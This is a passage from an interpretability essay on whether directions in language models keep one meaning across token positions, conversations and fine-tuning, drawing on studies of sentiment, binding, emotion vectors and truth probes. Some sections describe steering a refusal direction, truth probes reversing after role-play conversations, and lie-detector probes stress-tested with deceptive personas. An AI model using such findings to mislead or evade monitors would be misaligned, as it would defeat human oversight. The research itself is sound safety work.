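Take the sentence "Ann loved the soup, but Bob hated it." Suppose each word and punctuation mark is one token, and a model has a direction whose activity is high for positive sentiment and low for negative. The model processes the text from left to right, so the state at each position can reflect only the text up to that point.

| Text token | What the direction's activity there might concern |
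|---|---|
| Ann | Associations of the name, since nothing else has appeared yet |
| loved | The word "loved", or Ann's attitude to something |
| the | Ann's attitude, carried forward |
| soup | The word "soup", or the soup as Ann sees it |
| , | The clause that has just ended |
| but | That clause, or a guess that the next one will be negative |
| Bob | Bob's attitude, which the model can only guess from "but" |
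| hated | The word "hated", or Bob's attitude |
| it | The soup as Bob sees it, or as Ann does |
| . | Bob's clause, or the whole sentence |

A high value at the comma fits both "the last few words were positive" and "Ann liked the soup", so measuring the activity can't tell us which is right. The researcher has to change the value and see which of the model's answers change. For example, she could lower the activity only at the comma, then ask the model how Ann felt about the soup and how Bob felt. If only the answer about Ann changes, the model uses the comma's state as information about Ann.

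### "Here", "this" and "I"

Philosophers call words like "here", "this" and "I" *indexicals*. The word "I" refers to a different person in each speaker's mouth, but it follows one rule, which is to pick out whoever is speaking. David Kaplan called this constant rule the word's *character*. A direction could work in the same way. Its content at position $t$ would be

$$\text{“}r(t)\text{ is positive”}$$

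where $r$ is a fixed rule, such as "the clause that ends here". There would be one vehicle, and its content would shift with its position, much as Oscar and his Twin Earth double have one vehicle with two contents. (This assumes that the rule stays fixed, although some directions seem to reverse during a conversation.)

If the sentiment direction follows this rule, raising its activity at the full stop should make the answer about Bob more positive and leave the answer about Ann unchanged. Lowering it at the comma should affect only the answer about Ann.

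Those results would also fit a simpler account, in which the direction means only "positive" and another vector in the same state supplies the subject, for instance by marking the state as Ann's. To distinguish the two accounts, the researcher could move the comma's whole state to the position of the full stop. The state should now be about Bob if the position determines the subject, but still about Ann if a vector inside the state does.

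We would have evidence of two vehicles if the direction that works at the comma had no effect at the full stop and a different direction worked there instead. The evidence would be stronger if both directions were active at a single position and changing each one had a different effect.

On Piccinini's account, a difference in effect between token positions isn't enough by itself to make one direction two vehicles. An attention head that attends mainly to commas will pick up the direction there but not at adjectives, yet the basic components would respond to it in the same way wherever they received it.

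### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted a sentiment direction on the adjectives in made-up film reviews, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. They then looked at other token positions and found the direction active at punctuation as well as at emotional words.

One experiment used short stories about two people, such as John, who hates parties, and Mark, who loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends "John feels very". The researchers compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. They then replaced the values that attention heads read from parts of the story with those from a version in which the attitudes were reversed. They also fixed how much attention each position received, so that the heads couldn't shift attention to other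 positions.

Replacing the whole phrase about parties, including its comma, reduced the difference between the two scores by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%. By the end of the story, the commas therefore matter about as much as the words that express the attitude.

Punctuation mattered more when the attitude was expressed further back in the text. With no extra text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. When the researchers inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text, the ratio rose to 1.15.

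These replacements changed everything that the heads read from the commas, so they don't isolate the effect of the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues isolated it by testing Pythia-2.8b on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Replacing each comma's entire state with that of an average comma lowered accuracy to 81%, so the sentiment direction accounts for nearly everything that the commas contribute to this task.

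This is good evidence that the vehicle is the same at both kinds of position, since the researchers found the direction at adjectives and it still had an effect at commas. The content can't be quite the same, because a comma has no sentiment of its own. But we can't tell from accuracy on whole reviews whether a comma's state represents the sentiment of the last clause or of all the text so far.

In the party stories, the important heads attended mostly to the comma after the phrase about the person in question, John or Mark. A head can't identify John's comma from sentiment, so the model must connect each person with a comma in some other way.

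### Labels that move with a state

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a similar problem. A model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to say which city Bob lives in. It must keep track of which country goes with which person. They proposed that the model adds a matching label to the two members of each pair. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the states are

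$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad\text{and}\quad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the person and the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the labels. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

They couldn't measure the labels directly, but they could estimate the difference between the first and second by averaging over 500 contexts. They then added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

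Feng and Steinhardt also adjusted the position information that attention uses, so that the stored states for Alice and Bob gradually swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if the model matched people with countries by position. Moving the countries' states slightly raised the scores of countries in later positions, whichever person they belonged to.

The labels are therefore more like $x$ in algebra, which stands for one thing throughout a problem and may stand for another in the next. They differ from "here" because they keep their referents when the states move, and they aren't quite names because the first pair in any context gets the same label, whoever the person is.

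Labels also carried over between tasks. In a version with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from other material. Labels from the original task gave 88% accuracy, and labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, where guessing would give 33%. Labels from short biographies, whose attributes were several tokens long, gave only 47%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

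If a comma's state contains a label like this, the sentiment direction could mean only "positive" at every position, and the label would connect that to John or Mark. The experiments on sentiment and on binding are compatible with this account, but deciding whether it is right would require moving a comma's state to another clause, which neither did.

### Present speaker and other speaker

A direction whose subject depends on who is talking would be a better candidate for an indexical. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with each speaker assigned an emotion at random. For each emotion, they built four vectors by measuring the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion separately on the human's turns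 and on the assistant's turns.

The fear vectors grouped by whether the person feeling the fear was speaking, rather than by whether that person was the human or the assistant. This is evidence against the model having one direction for the human's fear and another for the assistant's. The vector for the human's fear on the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's fear on the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the fear of whoever wasn't speaking were also similar to each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the speaker's fear. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

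We would expect this if one direction meant "I am afraid" and another meant "you are afraid". Each follows a constant rule, but its referent changes when the turn passes to the other person. The two directions are still separate vehicles, because they differ from each other and have different effects. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the present-speaker vector for fear to the model's reply to "Hi, Claude.", the reply became a frightened plea for help. Adding the other-speaker vector for fear made the model offer reassurance, and adding the one for anger made it apologize.

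Some of the steered replies were incoherent, and it isn't entirely clear what the other-speaker vectors represent. The vector for the other speaker's anger had a cosine of 0.36 with the present speaker's "sorry" vector and 0.34 with the present speaker's "guilty" vector, so it may represent the reaction to an angry person as well as the anger.

The representation of the present speaker's emotion doesn't exactly match what the speaker feels, either. In one prompt, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, even on the user's own words. The user isn't terrified, so the activity seems to reflect the danger of the situation. The researchers built this vector from stories, but their story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the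 other-speaker ones.

Activity at a token can also relate to text that the model has not yet written. The researchers gave the model eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those suited to a reply. They measured the activity of the emotion vectors at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon just before the assistant's reply. Activity during the reply correlated more strongly with activity at the colon (0.87) than at the punctuation mark (0.59).

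In another experiment, the text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At each second mention, the activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and higher in later ones. So an emotion vector's activation may relate to the speaker, the situation, the coming reply or someone the speaker mentions.

Sofroniew and colleagues cover all of these cases by saying that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that position. This rule is the same at every position, but it is so broad that almost any activity would fit it after the fact. To test an indexical reading, a researcher would have to state in advance whose emotion is relevant at each position, then check whether changing the activity there affects what the model writes about that person.

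They also looked for a vector that would represent a character's emotion at every position, whether or not it was relevant there. A probe they trained for this did well on new dialogues of the same kinds as those in its training data. But on ordinary documents its activity was very low, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The model may store the emotion in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or it may not need to store it continuously, because attention can look up the earlier positions where the emotion was active. In that case, the model represents a character's fear only at separate tokens in the conversation, and not at the tokens between them.

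### Two numbers at one position

One position may also have to carry the same kind of information about two things. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is" when the blanks contain two-digit numbers. At the first number's position, the size of $y_1$ lies along a direction $u$. At the second number's position, the size of $y_2$ lies along $v_2$. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number's size to the second position, where it lies along a further direction $v_1$. The relevant part of the state there becomes

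$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn each number into an amount of activity. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is −0.08, so they are almost perpendicular.

The model needs two directions here. If it used one direction $v$ and one function $f$ for both numbers, the state would contain $v\,(f(y_1) + f(y_2))$. This vector is the same for 60 and 10 as for 10 and 60, so it wouldn't encode which number came first.

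To check that the model uses these directions, Hindupur and colleagues copied the activity along each one from one prompt to another. For example, the larger of 12 and 61 is 61. When they copied the activity along $u$ from a prompt with 99 and 61 to the position of the 12, the model answered 12. It now chose the first number as the larger but still read that number's digits from the prompt.

They scored each direction by how often the copied activity switched the model's choice in this way, over 400 tests:

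| Direction copied | First number differs between prompts | Second number differs between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, at the first number | 94% | Not tested |
| $v_1$, at the second number | 46% | 0% |
| $v_2$, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ as a plane | 81% | 95% |

The zeros are a check that each direction carries only its own number. For $v_1$, the score rose from 46% to 71% when the researchers inserted the activity just before the feed-forward block instead of in the attention head's output.

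These results meet the stricter standard for two vehicles, since $v_1$ and $v_2$ are active at the same position and changing each has its own effect. The directions $u$ and $v_2$ are more alike than $v_1$ and $v_2$, which suggests that $u$ and $v_2$ are versions of one vehicle for "the number here", and $v_1$ is a separate vehicle for "the earlier number". Inserting activity along $u$ at the second position would test this interpretation more directly than measuring a cosine.

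By layer 15, the state at the second number also has a direction for the result of the comparison. Hindupur and colleagues fitted it on prompts where the first number differed. It switched the model's choice in 100% of new tests of that kind, and in 65.5% of tests where the second number differed. The direction therefore works in both cases, but less reliably in the second. The model may represent the result slightly differently in the two cases, or the fitting method may have picked up something specific to the first. The method can overfit when it has few examples. With only 16, one fit scored 100% on those examples and 69% on new ones, so the researchers used 128.

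With three numbers, the model computes at the second and third positions whether the number there is the largest so far:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_t = \max(y_1,\dots,y_t)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This content is clearly indexical, because the same question is about a different number at each position. It is less clear whether a single vehicle carries the answer, since the researchers fitted a separate direction at each position. If the direction fitted at the second number also worked at the third, that would be evidence for a single vehicle.

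### Harmfulness and refusal

A researcher who reads a state at the wrong position can mistake one representation for another, particularly when the things they represent usually occur together. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

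*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused clustered with other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they clustered with requests that received the same response. In a post with the same title, the researchers add that none of the neighbouring positions they checked grouped requests by harmfulness in this way.

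Zhao and colleagues then steered models on harmless requests, using a direction taken from each position. Both directions made the models refuse, so the directions pass the same-effect test on these prompts. The researchers then added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

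Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. But refusals often begin with "No", and in the discussion below the post, the researchers accept that the direction may work by producing refusal words rather than by making the model decline to answer. The "No" could therefore come from the steering, in which case it would be weak evidence about the model's judgment. The two directions still have different effects, which is enough to count them as two vehicles.

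If a researcher trains a probe at the end of the prompt using only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, the labels for harm and refusal are identical. She may then call the result a harmfulness direction when it mostly tracks refusal. Moving the same probe to the end of the instruction wouldn't correct this, because the model represents harmfulness along a different direction there. She would have to fit a new probe at that position and test it on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

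## One direction with different contents in different contexts

A direction's apparent meaning can change even when the layer and the kind of token stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separates true answers from false ones, then measured answers along it over several conversations. By the end of some conversations, false answers on certain topics scored higher on this direction than true ones. The model's weights hadn't changed, so either the same representation had acquired new content or the direction had never meant quite what it seemed to.

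### Measuring truth at the answer

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't do well by favoring one word. Some questions were generic, covering basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

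The researchers put each question to the model twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as its reply, and recorded the residual stream while the model processed that word. This let them see how the model represented answers it would never have given on its own. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict from these states whether the filled-in answer was correct.

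Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the regression's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before conversion to a probability. With $a_i^+$ for the correct answer and $a_i^-$ for the incorrect one, they defined

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

A correct answer that scores 2 and an incorrect one that scores −1 add 3 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 1, the pair adds −2. Because the score is linear, $\phi = w \cdot h + b$, each pair adds $w \cdot (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$. Anything a conversation adds equally to both states cancels out, so a general drift towards "false" can't make the margin negative. One conversation did cause a drift like this, but the incorrect answers also came to score higher than the correct ones.

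### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After these three turns, the margin on new science questions was negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

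The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts that answer is also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labelled by what is true, so that it had to score the correct answer higher even when the model would have given the incorrect one. They used this probe for the conversations that followed.

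### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers replayed two scripted conversations to Gemma as if it had written the AI's lines. One came from a published dialogue about whether a language model is conscious. A language model wrote the other for the study. In it, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ends up describing itself as a god.

The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin on questions about the topic became negative. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It also held across most of the layers where the probe could reliably read truth, starting about a third of the way through the network. Checking other layers matters because the researchers chose their main layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations,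 which favours layers where the margin on those questions stays steady.

Gemma's own answers changed too. Its accuracy was:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
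| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma scored 0%, answering as a consistent believer in chakras would. Saying "Yes" to everything would have scored 50%, since half the correct answers were "Yes".

The probe's scores could change back quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, the researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the AI reviews and criticises its earlier claims. The margin on chakra questions recovered much of the way but stayed negative. The same exchange lowered the margin on generic questions, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly, so the probe doesn't simply follow the model's answers.

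Fiction moved the margin far less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the AI told a story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

The reversals were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent from the 4-billion one. The smaller model may be worse at using a long context. The researchers couldn't repeat the consciousness experiment on Qwen3 14B, which answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly with no conversation.

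They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for "Yes" and "No". They kept the 70 runs out of 100 that labelled at least 90% of new generic questions correctly with no earlier conversation. After a long conversation, many of the directions from these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions. Whether a direction still labels generic questions correctly after a long conversation therefore depends partly on how a researcher finds it.

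Finally, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token *before* the answer, for whether the correct answer is "Yes", and used it to steer Gemma. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed Gemma towards "No" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed Gemma towards "Yes".

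This doesn't test the states in the main experiments. Those states come after the answer, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge they had no straightforward way to check what the states cause. They also studied few conversations and few concepts, didn't identify the mechanism, and couldn't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. The lack of causal evidence matters most here because the same-effect test depends on it.

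### Did the content change?

A negative margin could mean that the direction still represents truth but Gemma now misrepresents false claims about chakras as true. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 30 degrees on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, we normally conclude that the weather has changed, not that the thermometer's readings mean something new.

Lampinen and colleagues think that role-play is a better explanation than a change of belief, because the margin swings back as soon as the other side speaks. If they are right, there are at least four ways to describe what happened to the direction:

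- It is the same vehicle, but its content has changed.
- It is the same vehicle, and its content was always broader than truth, such as "true according to the role being played".
- The vehicle was never the direction alone, but the direction together with its context.
- The probe never tracked a representation of truth.

### A new content for the same vehicle

In the chakras conversation, the direction reversed for questions about chakras but not for generic questions. If it had come to mean "false" during that conversation, it should have reversed for every question. The direction would instead have to mean "true" when the question is about sound in space and "false" when it is about chakras, at the same layer and token position.

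The change in Gemma's answers is also hard to explain on this account. By the end of the conversation, correct answers about chakras had low scores. If a low score now meant "true", Gemma would still be representing those answers as true, and we would need another explanation for why it got every question wrong. It could have given wrong answers to fit the conversation while still representing the facts correctly, but its later layers would then need some way to distinguish the questions for which the scores were reversed.

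Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a reason to resist such a description. They propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, used by the model in a way that suits beliefs, and *uniform*, meaning that we can read it the same way in every subject area. They say that if a direction flipped with the subject matter, this would count as a different way of decoding.

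Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein require it for a practical reason. They want to find out what a model believes on topics where we don't already know the answer, and on those topics a researcher couldn't tell whether the direction had flipped. A direction that fails this requirement could still be a single vehicle that is hard to read. The two authors also leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation, because new information can be a good reason to change them.

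### Truth according to a role

The direction has the same content in every context if a high score always means "true according to whoever the model is playing". Someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so scores on generic questions should hold steady. In a debate, the margin should change with the speaker, even though almost all the earlier text is the same from one turn to the next. A storyteller needn't believe in people who live inside the sun, so telling a story about them needn't change the scores. Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, which would explain why a probe could be fitted that still worked during the game.

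This also fits the changes in Gemma's answers, including the drop to 63.3% on questions about its identity in a conversation where it calls itself a god. The content would be indexical, like that of the word "I".

Studies of other truth probes suggest that roles don't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people and types, such as Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible aether carries light. With a system prompt describing the persona, the model always identified itself as that person when asked. Yet false statements that the persona would have believed still scored close to other false statements. For all 15 personas, they scored slightly higher than false statements the persona would have rejected, but if the direction meant "true according to the role", they should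 have scored like true statements.

Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction that separates what a persona would believe from what it would reject. Its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003. Their results may disagree with those of Lampinen and colleagues because they used a different model, or because a system prompt changes a model less than a long conversation in which it has apparently been defending a view. The disagreement probably isn't due to where the states were read. Sturgeon and colleagues read them from statements in the user's turn, and Lampinen and colleagues from the model's own answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's turn.

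von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested Gemma 3 27B itself. They collected true answers from the model as an ordinary assistant and false ones from the model as, for example, a flat-earther. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same flat-earther prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal which was true. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives 0.

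Their own probe averaged 0.900 on Gemma across 15 personas. Even when Gemma would normally speak as a flat-earther, its states distinguished the real facts from the flat-earther's claims. The probe's lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. These were single exchanges, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a long conversation. A researcher could test this by running the probe on the chakras conversation. If its margin stayed positive while the margin of Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed, Gemma would have separate directions for what is true and for what its role accepts.

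### The direction together with its context

The idea that a direction has a meaning only within certain contexts predates current chat models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

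Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 such patterns per neuron across four datasets. They proposed that some directions represent a concept only in the region of activation space that one dataset occupies. But random directions produced clear patterns about as often as neurons did (82% versus 80% of the time). BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. The results for neuron 221 are therefore weak evidence that it has three contents. Lampinen and colleagues have stronger evidence of a real change, because they compared answers to the same questions before and after a conversation.

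The philosopher Daniel Burnston defends a context-dependent view of the brain in iCog's *Functional localisation*. In area MT, a part of the visual system that textbooks say represents motion, over 93% of cells also represent rough distance from the viewer, and many do so when nothing is moving. Burnston argues that what a response in MT represents depends on the context. He would describe the area with an open-ended list that pairs each content with the contexts in which MT represents it. In a new context, the starting hypothesis should be that MT does something it already does elsewhere.

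Following Burnston, we could say that Gemma's direction represents truth for generic questions and something else for questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. This description would be accurate, but we could write a similar one for any pattern of reversals. Burnston accepts that such descriptions guide research without predicting what will happen in new contexts. The role account is more informative because it predicts which topics will reverse and when they will change back.

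Burnston adds that if MT's content shifts, other brain areas must interact with it differently in each context, and there should be mechanisms for this. The steering result is the closest thing to evidence of this in Gemma, since the same vector pushed towards "Yes" in one context and "No" in another. But the effect can reverse while the content stays the same. Someone who believes the answer is yes will say "yes" when being honest and "no" when lying. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two behave very differently. The vector may have represented "the correct answer is yes" throughout, while the conversation changed how Gemma used that information.

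Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, keeps one description across contexts by distinguishing the competence to perform a function from the performance of it. MT can be competent to signal both motion and depth at all times, even if it signals only one of them on a given occasion.

This distinction applies well to a language model because its weights are fixed during a conversation, so how the later layers would respond to any possible state is fixed too. Schneider's total computational role covers all those possible states, so on her account the direction remains one vehicle however much its effects vary. The same is true on Piccinini's account if we include the weights in the architecture. We would count a new vehicle for each context only if our standard considered just the effects within that context.

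### A probe that never tracked truth

Lampinen and colleagues' second probe had learned to ignore whether an answer was the one Gemma would give. It hadn't necessarily learned to ignore what Gemma's role would accept. Consider the factually correct answer to a question in three situations:

| Situation | Is it true? | Would Gemma give it? | Would the role accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
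| Opposite day | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Question about chakras after the chakras conversation | Yes | No | No |

The training examples came only from the situations in the first two rows, where truth and the role's opinion always agree, so a probe for either would have fitted the examples equally well. In the third row the two disagree, and the probe matched the role's opinion. If it had been tracking that opinion from the beginning, no representation of truth changed during the conversation.

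This is compatible with saying that the direction means "true according to the role", but it is a weaker claim. A probe can track a role's opinions even if the model has no internal state that represents them. For instance, the probe might detect whether an answer agrees with the earlier text. To separate truth from the role's opinion, the training data would need examples in which a role is sincerely wrong. Claims that are true only in a story might help, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) already has separate datasets for fictional and empirical truth.

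Probes can also reverse without any role-play. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements about which country a city is in ranked negated statements the wrong way round. It seems to have learned whether the city and country belong together, which makes "Paris is not in France" look true. Other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly, so the information about truth was available in the models' states.

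von Klinski and colleagues produced even clearer reversals in Gemma 3. In one test, they told the model to put its answer in square brackets and asked "What is 7+6?" They compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. A probe trained on true and false statements, some of them negated, had an AUROC of 0.035 on questions like this. It almost always gave the higher score to the answer that followed the instruction.

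In another test, the model played Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allowed the reply to agree or disagree with her. The same probe scored 0.000, so it ranked Nora's false answer above the true one in every comparison. The researchers then trained a new probe with extra examples whose system prompts instructed the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". The new probe scored 0.988 on the brackets test and 0.999 on Nora. The reversals came from the first probe's training data, not from a change in the model during a conversation.

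The same explanation may not account for the chakras result. The extra examples that made von Klinski and colleagues' probe robust to personas are very similar to opposite day, yet the opposite-day examples didn't prevent Lampinen and colleagues' probe from reversing. The two probes also differ in the token they read, the rest of their training data and the length of the conversations, and any of these could matter.

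The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that the direction's content changes completely between contexts. "True according to the role" fits Lampinen and colleagues' results best, but the persona studies show that it can't be the content of every direction researchers have called a truth direction. It is unclear whether Gemma uses the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found.

### Sparse autoencoders and earlier text

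Lampinen and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually give each latent one label and assume that it applies throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine a related assumption that is built into the training. An SAE's loss adds a separate sparsity penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ for the latents $z_t$ at each position $t$. If we interpret the penalty as a prior probability, this amounts to assuming that

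$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

The probability is a product of one term per position. The latents at one position are therefore independent of those at the next, and the expected number of active latents is the same at the beginning of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations grows as a text goes on. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new, and applies a sparsity penalty only to the new part.

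They tried both methods on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while a standard SAE grouped them by the misleading one. The predictable part also captured much more of the slowly changing information in the activations of Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs.

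A feature's activation can depend heavily on earlier text while its content stays the same. If a latent for French is active on one word, it will probably be active on the next, and it means the same thing on both. Lubana and colleagues show that SAEs rely on poor assumptions about *when* features are active. This is a reason to be careful with SAEs in long conversations, but not evidence that any latent changes meaning.

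### Changing the state at the answer

A more direct test would be to change the states that Lampinen and colleagues probed and see how the model's later replies change. These states come after the answer, but they can still affect the rest of the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly models kept to a claim by asking "Are you sure?" and saying that many experts disagreed. A researcher could increase the activity along the truth direction at the word "Yes", then challenge the model in the same way.

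If the direction means "true according to the role", increasing the activation along it should make the model more likely to defend its answer in both the ordinary conversation and the chakras conversation. The increase should have little effect if the user asks the model to drop the role and say what is really true. If the direction's content has reversed for chakra questions, the same increase should make the model defend its answer in the ordinary conversation and retract it in the chakras conversation.

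If the vehicle were the direction together with its context, the results would at first show the same pattern as a reversal of the direction's content. To tell these apart, the researcher could replace the rest of the state at "Yes" with the corresponding part of a state from an ordinary conversation, without changing the activity along the direction. If this restored the usual effect, the rest of the state would help determine the content. If raising the activity changed the model's replies no more than adding a random vector of the same length, the probe would have found a direction that predicts truth in some contexts but that the model doesn't use to represent truth.

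## The same feature after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a conversation. Afterwards, a feature may point in a different direction, be active on different texts or have different effects, and any one of these can change without the other two.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests that were trained on base models from four families and then tested on two kinds of successor, a reasoning model and a chat model. The direction for harmfulness had turned by up to 35 degrees in the successors, but the old probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. This is not very surprising, because even after a 35-degree turn, a probe along the old direction still picks up 82% of the difference between the two groups (the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82).

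Fine-tuning can change which inputs activate a direction while leaving the direction almost unchanged. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found pairs of nearly identical directions, one in each version, and in some pairs the two directions were active on almost entirely different texts.

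Fine-tuning can change a feature's effects without changing its direction or when it is active. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes only the layers above layer 10. The states at layer 10 stay the same on every text, so the features there keep the same directions and activations. But if the later layers learn to produce a refusal whenever a "harmful request" direction at layer 10 is active, that direction now causes refusals. A researcher who compared the two versions only at layer 10 would find no difference.

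### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

Researchers call the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model *model diffing*. Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders for this as well as for comparing layers, with the two versions of the model taking the place of the layers. Latent $j$ has a single activation $f_j(x)$ on each text token and two decoder vectors, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$, one for reconstructing each version's state. To decide whether a latent belongs to both versions or only one, researchers compare the lengths of these vectors:

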